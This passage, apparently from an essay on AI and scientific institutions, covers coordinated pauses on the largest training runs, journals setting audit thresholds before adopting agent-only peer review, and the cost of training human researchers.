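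This argument is convincing for ordinary theoretical research, which two people at Purdue could do with a few subscriptions, but less so for the largest runs. If only five organizations can afford such a run, an agreement among those five is enough, at least until prices fall. Even a company that pauses alone gains everyone some time if its nearest competitor needs six months to catch up. An agreement on the largest runs would be easier to reach now than in five years, when there will be more possible competitors.

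Such an agreement would matter most in AI research, where unchecked results can build on one another. The outside assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could help verify a pause.

The reply also doesn't apply to limits on using other people's time, such as arXiv's cap on submissions. A journal that accepts only as many papers as its referees can read properly loses submissions to competitors but keeps control of its standards.

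### Deciding in advance

Institutions can also agree in advance on what they will do when AI systems reach a certain level. Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend this because institutions take years to change, while models improve within months. They want each level defined by a measurement that people can repeat on every new model, so nobody has to argue about whether AI has reached it.

For example, a mathematics journal might promise to start publishing papers reviewed only by agents if experts find no errors in a random sample of 300. It would repeat the audit whenever it changed the reviewing model, and return to human referees if a later sample contained more than six errors. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample would contain that many errors by chance only about 3% of the time.

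With a new model every two months, the journal would need six audits a year, or 10,800 hours of expert time. That is full-time work for about six people who know the subject well enough to find mistakes that agents missed. A large field could share the work, but a small one might not have six such people to spare.

Gusev and Bernal Neira want governments and universities to fund the training of researchers as infrastructure, even though a laboratory would get more results by spending the same money on computing. They admit that they don't know how to teach judgment without the years of routine work that used to develop it. In one experiment they cite, students with unrestricted access to an AI model did better on exercises but worse once they lost access. Students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers avoided this harm, but they did no better on their own than students who had never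 used AI.
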